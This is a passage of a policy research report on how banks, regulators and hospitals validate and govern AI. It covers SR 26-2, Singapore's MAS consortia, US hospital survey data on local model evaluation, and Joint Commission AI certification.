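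The agencies left generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, out of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning. At a large bank, it would apply to the credit model above but not to a chatbot that explains loan terms to applicants. The agencies told banks to rely on their existing risk management to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools.

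The largest change is in enforcement. The agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they kept the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an unvalidated credit model can therefore still object, but must now argue that the bank is behaving unsafely or unlawfully, not just that it departed from the guidance. The effect will depend on how often examiners are willing to make this harder argument.

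The agencies also relaxed their position on who should validate models. SR 11-7 generally called for validators who had no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result. SR 26-2 still calls for independence in effective challenge, but gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the bank's organisational structure. This could help a small team with one excellent validator, but it could also make it easier for a bank to let validators report to the executive whose model they are checking.

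The agencies cited supervisory experience and industry feedback as reasons for the revision but did not name any association. According to Orrick, the feedback was that supervisors had applied the old guidance more prescriptively than intended, especially to community banks. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the new guidance, notes that the OCC told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year. The new threshold and looser wording fit these complaints well, but the complaints do not explain the exclusion of generative AI.

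Some in the industry were unhappy with that exclusion. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that it left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own. In April the OCC said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned.

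### A before-and-after test

SR 26-2 makes it possible to test how much of banks' model validation depended on supervisors. Banks no longer face the threat of supervisory criticism, but they still have validation staff, trade associations and industry frameworks. If they stop validating important models, the practice probably depended on supervision. If they continue, they may value validation for its own sake, or industry norms may now be strong enough to sustain it.

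The $30 billion threshold also provides a comparison group. Suppose the share of high-risk models validated before first use falls 15 points at banks just below the threshold, from 80% to 65%, and 5 points at banks just above it, from 90% to 85%. The 10-point difference estimates the effect of being left out of the guidance, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It would understate the effect of SR 26-2 as a whole, because the larger banks also no longer face the threat of criticism.

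Researchers would have to count only high-risk models, since the agencies wanted fewer reviews of trivial ones. They would also need data from before the OCC's 2025 statement to community banks, which had already eased the pressure on some of those banks. A small change in the first year would prove little, because banks have already paid for the staff and software.

The public data for such a test do not seem to exist yet. Examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential. Risk.net runs a benchmarking series on banks' model risk practices and offers part of the underlying data to subscribers. The series could become a source if it follows the same banks over time.

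The test would provide more evidence about supervisors than about industry groups. To find out whether a framework keeps validation going, researchers would have to compare banks that use it with banks that don't, but the banks that choose it probably differ in other ways that affect validation.

### Shared validation of vendor models

Banks have built something close to the shared laboratories that the Coalition for Health AI planned and abandoned. The Risk Management Association (RMA), a bankers' group now called the ProSight Financial Association, finds institutions that use the same vendor model and validates it once for all of them, which cuts the cost for each bank. ProSight's *Model Validation* page describes staff who have validated models for credit analysis and interest rate risk.

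The hospital laboratories never settled who would pay for testing. Banks had a reason to pay, because examiners expected them to validate the models they bought, and supervisors accept work by outside validators. This is probably the main reason the banking plan became a working service and the hospital plan did not, although vendor models in banking may also be more alike than AI products in medicine. If supervision is the main reason, the service has a problem, because the small banks that gain the most from sharing costs are also the ones SR 26-2 generally leaves out.

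A shared team can examine a vendor's model design once for all the banks, but it needs each bank's loan records to establish how well the model predicts defaults among that bank's borrowers. Pooling therefore saves the most on the parts of validation that are the same at every bank.

The association does not appear to have published the results of its validations, such as how many models failed or what the banks did about them. Vendors and banks would both have reasons to keep these results private. It has published other research, including a study of 62 banks that RMA (2022) announced with a warning about the risks of relying more heavily on new technology in lending. Its validation work is evidence that banks will buy shared checking, but it is unclear whether the checking changes what they deploy.

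Risk.net's *Outsourced model validation* reported on a similar project in Europe, where Crisil, a unit of Standard & Poor's, was working with HSBC and three other large European banks to pool the more repetitive parts of validation. The article raised doubts about whether this could work in practice, especially for US banks.

### The US industry framework

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework appeared in February 2026, two months before SR 26-2. More than 100 institutions contributed to the framework, which has 230 control objectives stating what a firm's controls should achieve. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* attributes it to the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee, through which financial regulators coordinate, and an AI group within the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry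 body. The two groups adapted a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology to the rules and consumer protection concerns of finance, and published a shared glossary of AI terms alongside it.

In the Treasury's announcement, Josh Magri, who heads the Cyber Risk Institute, endorses the framework as essential for both small and large institutions. The announcement gives no case study and no example of a bank that bought, changed or refused a system because of the framework. That was to be expected at publication, and a fair judgement would need evidence from banks that had used the framework for at least a year.

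Treasury officials presented both documents as a way to speed up adoption. Paras Malik, the department's chief AI officer, said they would help institutions move faster by reducing uncertainty. If that is right, their main effect would be earlier use of AI, which can't be measured by counting restricted or withdrawn systems. Earlier use could be a benefit if banks were holding back safe products because nobody knew which controls to apply, but a poor result if completing a checklist gave banks more confidence than their test results justified.

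The framework may matter more now than it did before April, because a large bank that wants to deploy a customer chatbot can no longer look to the supervisors' model risk guidance for the controls it needs. But examiners will not criticise a bank for ignoring SR 26-2, and they have even less reason to criticise one for ignoring a voluntary framework. The framework's influence will depend on whether boards, internal auditors and business partners ask for it.

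### Singapore's Veritas and MindForge consortia

In Singapore the supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), runs the industry groups. In 2018 MAS worked with the financial industry to write principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for AI. In November 2019 it began working with a consortium, Veritas, to turn them into methods firms could apply.

Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of fairness metrics* describes the first two projects. United Overseas Bank (UOB) and Element AI would develop fairness measures for credit scoring. HSBC would do the same for customer marketing, with the insurer IAG's Firemark Labs and the Gradient Institute. HSBC (2021) announced in January 2021 that it had completed its part.

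By February 2022 Veritas had 27 members. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies* lists five white papers and a free software toolkit that calculates fairness measures automatically. Swiss Re and Accenture applied the fairness method to insurance underwriting. UOB, AXA and Accenture applied a method for ethics and accountability to marketing and to detecting insurance fraud. Standard Chartered, HSBC and the AI company Truera worked on transparency in credit scoring and marketing.

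These case studies went beyond general principles by using real business problems, but the announcement doesn't report that any firm changed a loan policy, marketing campaign or fraud system as a result. MAS's chief fintech officer at the time, Sopnendu Mohanty, praised the project's "tangible outcomes", though most of what he described would count as outputs in this report. Pilots to build the methods into members' own governance were planned for the next phase.

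MAS and a group of banks launched a second project, MindForge, in mid-2023 to study generative AI. They published a risk framework that November and later extended the work to insurers and asset managers, and to other kinds of AI. *MAS Project MindForge*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, lists Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the partners.

Yeo (2026) reported in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* that a consortium of 24 firms completed the second phase in March 2026. The firms produced a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page handbook for the staff who do the work, and 23 pages of case studies from DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm.

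DBS, a Singaporean bank, contributed the case closest to a live deployment decision. It built CodeBuddy, a generative AI assistant for its programmers, and introduced it in phases with human oversight and strict data controls. DBS also keeps all its AI models in a central repository and assesses each proposed use for risk. Yeo presents these controls as the bank's own system and does not suggest that DBS adopted them because of MindForge.

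The asset manager BlackRock gave a similar account in QA Financial's *MAS sets global AI testing benchmark*. Its representative, Marko Milek, said the firm already had strong foundations in security, model management and supplier oversight, and had extended them to cover new AI risks. He praised MindForge for translating principles into risk management that firms could act on. In both cases, the handbooks seem mainly to reflect what large members already did. They could still be valuable if smaller firms adopt those practices, and evidence from smaller firms would be the most informative about MindForge's influence.

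### What MAS saw inside banks

MAS's 2024 review is better evidence than an announcement because the regulator examined what banks were doing. Most of the banks kept a formal inventory of their AI, usually in dedicated software, though a few still used spreadsheets. One bank required independent validation of all its AI. Most of the others required it only for higher-risk systems and let developers from another team, sometimes in the same reporting line, review the rest.

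The reviewers also found that most banks were using generative AI to help staff, not to serve customers without a human involved. The banks worried about false or unpredictable answers and wanted to learn how the technology behaved before taking greater risks. They typically limited pilots to a set period and number of users. These were real restrictions on use, but they date from mid-2024, when banks had little experience with such systems.

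It is difficult to credit a consortium with that caution. MindForge published its framework on generative AI risks more than six months before the review, so it could have had some influence. But the reasons the banks gave were ones any careful bank might have reached alone, and MAS did not attribute their decisions to MindForge.

There is somewhat better evidence that Veritas changed practice. When banks checked whether an AI system disadvantaged groups defined by attributes such as gender, race or age, they usually relied on fairness measures, and MAS gave the measures in the Veritas toolkit as an example. This may mean that some banks used the toolkit, in which case Veritas had become part of their procedures, or only that the toolkit contains measures of the kind they used. Either way, the example doesn't show whether any bank rejected or altered a model after measuring its fairness.

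The older discipline of model risk management had a clearer influence. Most banks had built their AI checks on existing standards for development, validation and monitoring. They commonly started from their existing definition of a model and had the model risk department decide what counted as AI. When Singapore's regulator, MAS, described good practice, it cited SR 11-7, guidance from US supervisors, to explain what independent validation means.

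MAS chose which banks to review, and banks outside the sample may well have been weaker. Because MAS set out to collect good practices for others to copy, it had no reason to dwell on failures. It named no banks and mostly used words such as "most" and "some" instead of counts. DataGuidance's *Singapore* describes an earlier MAS review, in 2022, of whether certain institutions' fairness policies worked in their actual uses of AI, so this was at least the second time MAS had compared policy with practice.

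### From voluntary work to expectation

The Singapore work has since moved from advice towards obligation. A-Team Insight's *Singapore Regulator Frames AI Risk Reduction Guidelines* links MAS's proposed guidelines to the 2024 review and to discussions with institutions. MAS opened a consultation on 13 November 2025, and MindForge released its handbook for executives the same month. The consortium designed its handbooks to accompany MAS's guidelines and to be updated to match them.

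ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities firms in Asia, told MAS in January that it strongly supported the aim of responsible adoption. MAS reported that respondents strongly supported guidelines based on principles and proportionate to risk. It issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) describes them as supervisory expectations for all financial institutions and all forms of AI.

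According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and staff capabilities follow a year later. The guidelines cover generative AI and agents, which US supervisors had left out of their guidance six months earlier. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on agents.

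Veritas and MindForge probably made this easier, because firms had tried out methods and MAS had seen which ones banks could carry out before it told the whole sector what it expected. But MAS led the consortia, inspected the banks and wrote the guidelines, so this case is weak evidence of what an industry group could achieve without a supervisor. MAS may not have needed a consortium to get this far. The central banks of Hong Kong and the Netherlands had published their own AI principles by 2019, and US supervisors had changed bank practice with SR 11-7 long before any of these groups existed.

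## Surveys of AI checking in hospitals and financial firms

Surveys cover far more organisations than the Singapore regulator's review of selected banks, but they rely on self-reporting. In a frequently cited American study, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on local data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Such models estimate, for example, which patients will develop sepsis or miss an appointment. Paige Nong and colleagues published the study in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, but the data are from 2023.

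The 61% and 44% are shares of the hospitals that used predictive models. MedTech Dive reported that 1,696 hospitals did, or about 65% of hospitals nationally. Some later writers have misread the percentages. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) applies them to 2,425 hospitals that it says used predictive models, but 2,425 is the number of hospitals that answered the question about use.

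### The national hospital survey

The data come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital IT. The association writes to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks the person who knows most about health IT, typically the chief information officer, to reply. Among the acute care hospitals that researchers study, 58% responded in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and independent. Researchers give extra weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but this corrects only for characteristics they have measured. If hospitals that never test their AI are less likely to return a questionnaire about it, the results will overstate how common testing is.

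The AHA asks what share of a hospital's predictive models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". Hospitals answer all, most, some, few, none or don't know. They answer separately for accuracy, bias and, since 2024, monitoring after deployment. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the federal health IT office, compares the first two years of responses.

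| Type of check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Monitoring after deployment | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

The 2023 figures are close to those of Nong's team, so that team was probably also counting hospitals that had checked most or all of their models. The share that had checked at least a few barely changed, from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias, so the improvement was in how many of their models hospitals checked. Almost no hospitals said they had checked none. For accuracy in 2024, the other answers leave only about 3% for that option.

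The results depend on which hospitals are counted. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models ran outside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' files. It found that 66% had evaluated most or all models for accuracy, 53% had done so for bias, and 53% had monitored them after deployment. The accuracy figure is five points below the federal one, compared with a rise of eight points from 2023 to 2024.

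The newest published evaluation figures appear to be from 2024, and hospitals' use of AI has changed a great deal since. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The share using generative tools built into their electronic health record rose from 32% to 61% in a year. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) included questions about local evaluation of generative tools, but Richwine and colleagues did not report the answers. The published evaluation figures therefore leave out the most common use of AI in hospitals, software that drafts notes from recorded consultations.

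### Which hospitals evaluate more

The figures below, from Chang and colleagues, show the share of hospitals with each characteristic that checked all or most of their predictive models. Belonging to a multi-hospital system makes the largest difference.

| Hospitals | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
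| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| Using the leading EHR vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% | 63% |
| Using other vendors | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% | 49% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 47% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 37% | 50% | 51% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% | 65% |
| Under 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% | 53% |

Nong's team also found more local evaluation at hospitals with higher operating margins and at those that built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The second finding makes sense because a hospital that built a model already has the data and analysts to test it, which a hospital that bought one may lack.

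These advantages tend to occur together. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2025, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in health systems were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to have built some of it themselves, after adjusting for size, ownership, finances and other characteristics. Hospitals with the highest margins were 15 points more likely to have done so than the rest.

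The larger the gap between hospitals in systems and independent hospitals, the more the selection effect can distort comparisons between consortium members and other hospitals. Suppose 90% of a consortium's hospitals belonged to systems, compared with 60% of other hospitals. At the 2024 rates, we would expect about 73% of consortium members and 62% of non-members to evaluate most of their models for accuracy, even if the consortium had done nothing. Differences in margins, vendors and in-house developers could widen this gap further.

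Even this crude comparison is impossible with the national survey, because it does not identify consortium members. None of the AI questions that the federal office lists for 2023 and 2024 covers consortium membership, and neither do those in the 2025 questionnaire or the 2026 one from the American Hospital Association (2026). A membership question would be easy to add, because the 2026 questionnaire already lists national networks for exchanging patient data by name and asks hospitals which ones they actively use.

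A similar question could list the Coalition for Health AI and other groups, and ask whether the hospital or its parent system belongs to any of them and when it joined. It should also ask both members and non-members whether staff used a named document from one of the groups to evaluate a model in the past year. It could then ask whether any evaluation that year led the hospital to reject, delay, alter or withdraw a product. Even before the AHA adds these questions, researchers could buy its existing survey data, match hospitals to a consortium's membership list, and compare the same hospitals before and after they joined.

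### Why evaluation rose

Most of the consortium outputs came too late to explain the rise. Hospitals answered the first survey between March and August 2023 and the second between April and September 2024. The Coalition for Health AI published a blueprint for trustworthy AI in April 2023, early enough to have contributed. But the Joint Commission issued its initial guidance in 2025 and launched its AI certification in June 2026, according to HIT Consultant (2026). The coalition's governance playbooks came out more than a year after the surveys.

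Better timing would not have settled the matter, because several other influences were pushing hospitals in the same direction. EHR vendors are the strongest candidate. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their EHR vendor. Accuracy evaluation rose by 11 points among customers of Epic, the leading vendor, and fell by one point among other hospitals. A vendor can change practice at hundreds of hospitals by adding a testing tool in a single software release. But Epic's customers may also be more likely to belong to large hospital systems. Evaluation rose by 10 points in those systems and fell at independent hospitals, so the published tables cannot separate the vendor's influence from the system's.

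Federal rules are another possible cause. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patchwork in which several agencies each oversee part of hospital AI. The federal health department, HHS, had already finalised its disclosure rule when the 2024 survey began, so vendors had reason to prepare the information. That rule did not require hospitals to test anything, but in April 2024 HHS also announced a nondiscrimination rule that covered hospitals' use of decision-support tools. Evaluation for bias then rose by 13 points, compared with eight for accuracy. The larger rise for bias is consistent with an effect of the nondiscrimination rule, though bias evaluation also started from a lower level and had more room to grow.

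The repeal of the disclosure rule offers a chance to check the rule's influence. In the 2026 survey, the AHA asked hospitals what share of their AI tools they had information on, covering development, testing and intended use. If the AHA repeats the question in 2027, after the repeal takes effect, the answers will show whether hospitals still get this information.

The effect of liability is harder to assess because none of the AI questions covers why hospitals test. A hospital's lawyers may want test records in case a patient sues over a missed diagnosis, but the patient's lawyers could use a test that found a fault as evidence against the hospital. Legal advice could therefore encourage testing at one hospital and discourage it at another.

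Staff capacity probably explains much of the difference between hospitals, and perhaps some of the trend. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that hospitals might skip thorough evaluation because of its cost, or because they lacked technical skill or financial incentive, believed nobody required it, or underestimated the possible harm. Hospitals in the same system can share analysts, so one new team may raise the reported rate at many of them.

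More staff would not fully solve the problem for small hospitals. Bielick and colleagues point out that a hospital may see too few cases of a rare condition for a local test to be informative. If a small hospital treated 20 patients with sepsis in a year and its model caught 14, the measured detection rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 86%. The hospital could not tell a good model from a poor one. Bielick and colleagues suggest networks in which similar hospitals pool their validation data. Pooling data is a better reason to have a consortium than writing another guide to local testing, because no small hospital can collect enough cases alone.

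### Evaluation and the timing of adoption

The survey's data on generative AI are the closest it comes to measuring deployment decisions. Everson and colleagues counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models. They then looked at whether the hospital used generative AI in its EHR in 2024 or planned to within a year.

Among hospitals that did only one check, 61% already used generative AI and 18% planned to. Among those that did all three, 40% used it and 40% planned to. The totals are nearly the same, 79% and 80%, so the hospitals that did more checks were about as interested in generative AI but slower to adopt it. The researchers thought some of these hospitals wanted stronger evidence before going ahead.

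If that is right, a habit of checking was associated with delay, and delaying is a real deployment decision. Among hospitals that used or planned to use generative AI, those with one check were about 28 percentage points more likely to be using it already than those with all three. Part of that gap came from other differences between the hospitals, and it fell to 12 points after adjustment for ownership, vendor and other characteristics. For-profit hospitals, for example, reported unusually high rates of evaluation, but only 7% used generative AI in their EHR, although 51% planned to. Hospitals that did none of the checks were also slower than those that did one, so more checking did not always go with later adoption.

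### Financial firms

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have put similar questions to the financial firms they regulate. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports answers from nearly 120 firms. Three quarters were already using AI, and 84% had someone accountable for their approach to it. But only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partially understood it.

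The regulators linked partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers. These suppliers provided about a third of the firms' AI applications, up from 17% in the 2022 survey, which covered fewer firms. Hospitals seem to depend even more on outside suppliers for predictive AI, but the British figure is a share of applications, while the American 80% is the share of hospitals with at least one model from their EHR vendor.

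A firm can test a model it does not fully understand. For example, a bank can compare a vendor's predicted defaults with actual ones without knowing how the model made its predictions. It will have more trouble explaining why the predictions went wrong or judging whether they will hold up in a recession. The low figure for complete understanding therefore suggests that firms are limited in what they can check, not that they check nothing.

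Britain's rules for senior managers are a likely cause of the 84%. They already require many financial firms to make named executives responsible for parts of the business, and AI fits easily into that arrangement. Bank supervisors' expectations on model risk are another likely cause. The 84% should not be credited to an industry group, because the published results do not separate members of such groups from other firms and so cannot show whether membership made any further difference.

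In 2024, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating it, and 74% named more than one accountable person or group. Chang and colleagues compare this with the "three lines of defense" in finance, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. The comparison is generous, because the three lines in a bank have distinct jobs, while the hospital survey recorded only who was accountable. A quarter of hospitals named four accountable people or groups, which could mean that oversight was careful or that each assumed another had run the tests.

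### How far to trust the answers

The person completing the hospital survey may not know the details of testing. Respondents are typically chief information officers, but only 55% of hospitals named a senior technology executive as accountable for evaluation, and 41% named IT staff, so many respondents must be describing colleagues' work. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. Some of this increase may reflect more honest answers, but it casts doubt on what respondents report about how those models performed.

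Head offices may also be answering for many hospitals at once. In 2023, 85% of for-profit hospitals reported evaluating most models for accuracy, and 85% reported evaluating most for bias. In 2024, both figures were 83%. Such matches would be unlikely if each hospital had answered independently, but would make sense if a few large chains had supplied most of the answers. Over the same year, the share of for-profit hospitals with AI that reported using self-developed models fell from 83% to 43%. Someone at a chain reading the question differently is a more likely explanation than so many hospitals abandoning their own models.

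The word "evaluated" also covers very different work. A hospital could compare a year of alerts with patients' outcomes, or review 30 records in an afternoon, and give the same answer. A rural hospital can count a test that its parent system ran on patients at a city hospital, because the question covers the "hospital or health system." The AHA also doesn't ask what the test found. An outside evaluation of Epic's sepsis model, cited by Bielick and colleagues, gave it a score of 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital that got the same result and left the model running would still count as having evaluated it.

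Changes in survey wording can create false trends. According to the federal brief, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated with the EHR in 2024, but Richwine and colleagues put the figure at 57% in 2025. A change in the AHA's question probably explains at least part of the drop. The 2024 question included apps that staff launch from the EHR, while in 2025 the AHA asked about integrated and non-integrated tools separately. The same change will affect any comparison of evaluation rates between those two years.

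Commercial surveys give quite different results. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that a survey by the market research firm Eliciting Insights found that 59% of health systems used AI in 2025, compared with 81% of hospitals in the AHA's national survey. The firm polled only 120 systems, and a chain of 50 hospitals counts once in its survey but up to 50 times in the AHA's.

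*The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-written software in health care, reports that only 22% of 650 hospital leaders surveyed in 2025 were confident they could produce a complete AI audit trail within 30 days. This gives more reason to doubt high evaluation rates, but it does not directly contradict the national survey, since a hospital can test a model and keep poor records. The 2025 survey appears to be the one announced in Black Book Research's *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*, a press release promoting the financial benefits of AI governance, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

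Researchers could easily check how often that happens. They could take a random 100 of the hospitals that claim to have evaluated all their models, pick one model at each, and ask for the dated test report. If 60 hospitals produced one, the share among all such hospitals would probably be between about 50% and 70%. The reports would also show how reliable the survey's other answers are.

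## Certification of hospitals and health AI vendors

Hospitals can say in a survey that they have evaluated their AI without producing a test report, but a certification reviewer can ask to see one. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certificate in the responsible use of AI on 1 June 2026. On 29 July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced that it was the first to earn the certificate. The reviewers appear to have examined real work, but mostly to have confirmed what Hackensack was already doing.

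### Why hospitals heed the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission, founded in 1951, evaluates more than 23,000 health care organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). Hospitals heed it largely because of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Medicare pays only hospitals that meet federal conditions, and it accepts Joint Commission accreditation as evidence that they do. A hospital that loses accreditation therefore puts much of its income at risk. National Quality Forum's *Joint Commission Launches a Transformative Approach to Healthcare Accreditation* describes a new accreditation manual that marks more clearly which requirements come from the federal conditions.

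The AI certificate is voluntary. The Joint Commission's reputation can give it credibility, but a hospital can keep its accreditation and Medicare payments without the certificate.

The Joint Commission wrote the underlying guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which had earlier planned a network of testing labs. The Joint Commission started work before the two announced their partnership in June 2025. It met with groups from across the industry in September 2024, and it also surveyed the hospitals it accredits and reviewed several existing frameworks, including CHAI's. It would probably have produced some kind of AI guidance without CHAI, so CHAI is more likely to have influenced the details than the decision to issue guidance.

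### The guidance and the playbooks

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which the Joint Commission and CHAI published in September 2025, has seven elements. The last column below gives unofficial examples of records that would show a hospital had followed each one.

| Element | What hospitals should do | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Write AI policies, put someone with technical expertise in charge and keep the board informed | Committee decisions, board minutes |
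| Privacy and transparency | Protect patient data and, when appropriate, tell patients that AI directly affects their care | Patient notices, consent forms |
| Data security | Encrypt data, restrict access and limit what vendors may do with it | Access logs, vendor contracts |
| Quality monitoring | Ask vendors how they tested a tool, then keep checking it after deployment | Dated performance reports |
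| Reporting of safety events | Report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation | Incident files, submitted reports |
| Risk and bias | Check whether a tool works for the hospital's own patients, before and after deployment | Test results by patient group |
| Education and training | Train staff in each tool they use and its limits | Training records |

The guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI leaves hospitals a lot of room for interpretation. They should assess bias "when possible" and scale their monitoring to the risk, but the guidance sets no minimum accuracy or testing frequency. The two organizations called it an initial, high-level document and promised playbooks with more practical detail.

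CHAI (2026) released the playbooks on 27 May. More than 150 people took part in the workshops and working groups behind them. The playbooks cover eight areas: policy, organisational structures, resources, the life cycle of AI tools, risk assessment, data management, outside suppliers, and training.

CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for community clinics, lists first steps for governing AI. A clinic would start by listing the AI it already uses and naming someone to own the policy. It would then form a committee, create an intake process for new tools and budget for governance. Each tool would need a pre-deployment checklist, alerts for poor performance and criteria for switching it off. These last steps bear most directly on deployment decisions, because a clinic that has agreed in advance what counts as failure will find it harder to excuse a failing product.

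CHAI also provides a tool that clinics can use to rate a product's risk as low, medium or high on several factors. An appointment chatbot, for example, would be medium risk on closeness to the patient, because scheduling affects care only indirectly. It would be low risk on human oversight if a member of staff with the right expertise checked every booking before it took effect. If the vendor disclosed nothing about its training data, the chatbot would be high risk on data transparency. The clinic can then spend more time checking products with higher risk ratings.

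### What reviewers examine

The certificate covers five areas, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*: governance; data management; risk and bias reduction; monitoring and validation; and transparency, education and training. CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) says the playbooks directly informed the programme.

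The guidance listed reporting safety events to an outside body as a separate element, but none of the five headings mentions it. It may be included under monitoring. If the Joint Commission dropped it, the certificate lost the element most likely to help other hospitals, since one hospital's report of a dangerous software update could warn the rest.

Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) gives examples of what reviewers may look for in an applicant: written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, a plan for dealing with bias, staff education, and support for patients' consent and understanding.

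The fullest account of a review comes from Joel Klein, Hackensack's chief digital and information officer, in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). Klein said the Joint Commission used "tracers", as it does in its hospital inspections. The reviewer picked an AI tool from Hackensack's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data Hackensack had used to evaluate it, the steps Hackensack took to introduce it and how it had rated the risk. The reviewer then asked staff whether and how they used the tool. One emergency nurse described treating its output as one more piece of information about the patient, like a white blood cell count.

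Checking a hospital's contract history and evaluation, and asking several nurses to describe their routine, is a good way to find policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation has a policy that nobody follows. A hospital can write a policy in a week, but it would struggle to fabricate those records and get the nurses' accounts to match.

How well the method works depends on how many tools the reviewer traces. If a hospital has 200 AI tools in its inventory and has never properly checked 20 of them, a reviewer who traces three at random has about a 27% chance of picking at least one of the 20. Tracing ten raises the chance to about 66%. The reviewer can't pick a tool that is missing from the inventory, such as a public chatbot that staff may have started using without telling anyone.

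The certificate covers the organisation's procedures and does not validate any AI product. Klein's account suggests that reviewers look at evidence of a model's performance, but only to see whether the hospital evaluated the model. The published criteria set no minimum score for a model's performance. A hospital could test its sepsis model, find that it misses half of all cases, record a committee's decision to keep it, and perhaps still pass. A demanding reviewer might object, but a patient cannot infer from the certificate that the hospital's AI is accurate.

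The launch announcement, which MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026) largely reproduces, gives no fee, period of validity or grounds for withdrawal. The Joint Commission runs ordinary accreditation on a three-year cycle, which would be long for an AI certificate because a vendor can replace the model inside a product several times in that time. The certificate would be more useful if the Joint Commission could suspend it when a hospital stopped monitoring its tools.

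In a large health system, one certificate may cover many hospitals. The Joint Commission's older certification in the responsible use of health data reviews a sample of sites when a central office holds the certificate but individual hospitals do some of the work. If the Commission does the same for AI, patients at hospitals outside the sample will be relying on the central office to enforce its own rules.

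### What changed at Hackensack

Klein said AI had been part of Hackensack's digital identity "for years, long before the Joint Commission launched this new program". The network's medical informatics chief also said it had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). Klein presented the review as a chance to compare Hackensack's work with the rest of the industry.

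The dates support this account. Hackensack announced its certificate about eight weeks after the programme opened and nine weeks after CHAI released the playbooks. That is too little time for a large network to build an inventory, evaluate its tools and train its staff from scratch. Hackensack may have used the September 2025 guidance to prepare, but neither its announcement nor Klein's interview mentions a policy it rewrote or a tool it restricted or withdrew to pass.

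The certificate therefore seems mainly to have recorded what Hackensack was already doing. This is a fair use of certification, since patients and business partners could not easily have inspected Hackensack's procedures themselves, but it is not evidence that the Joint Commission or CHAI changed those procedures. Because the strongest organisations usually apply first, later applicants would be better evidence of whether certification changes practice, especially any that failed on their first attempt.

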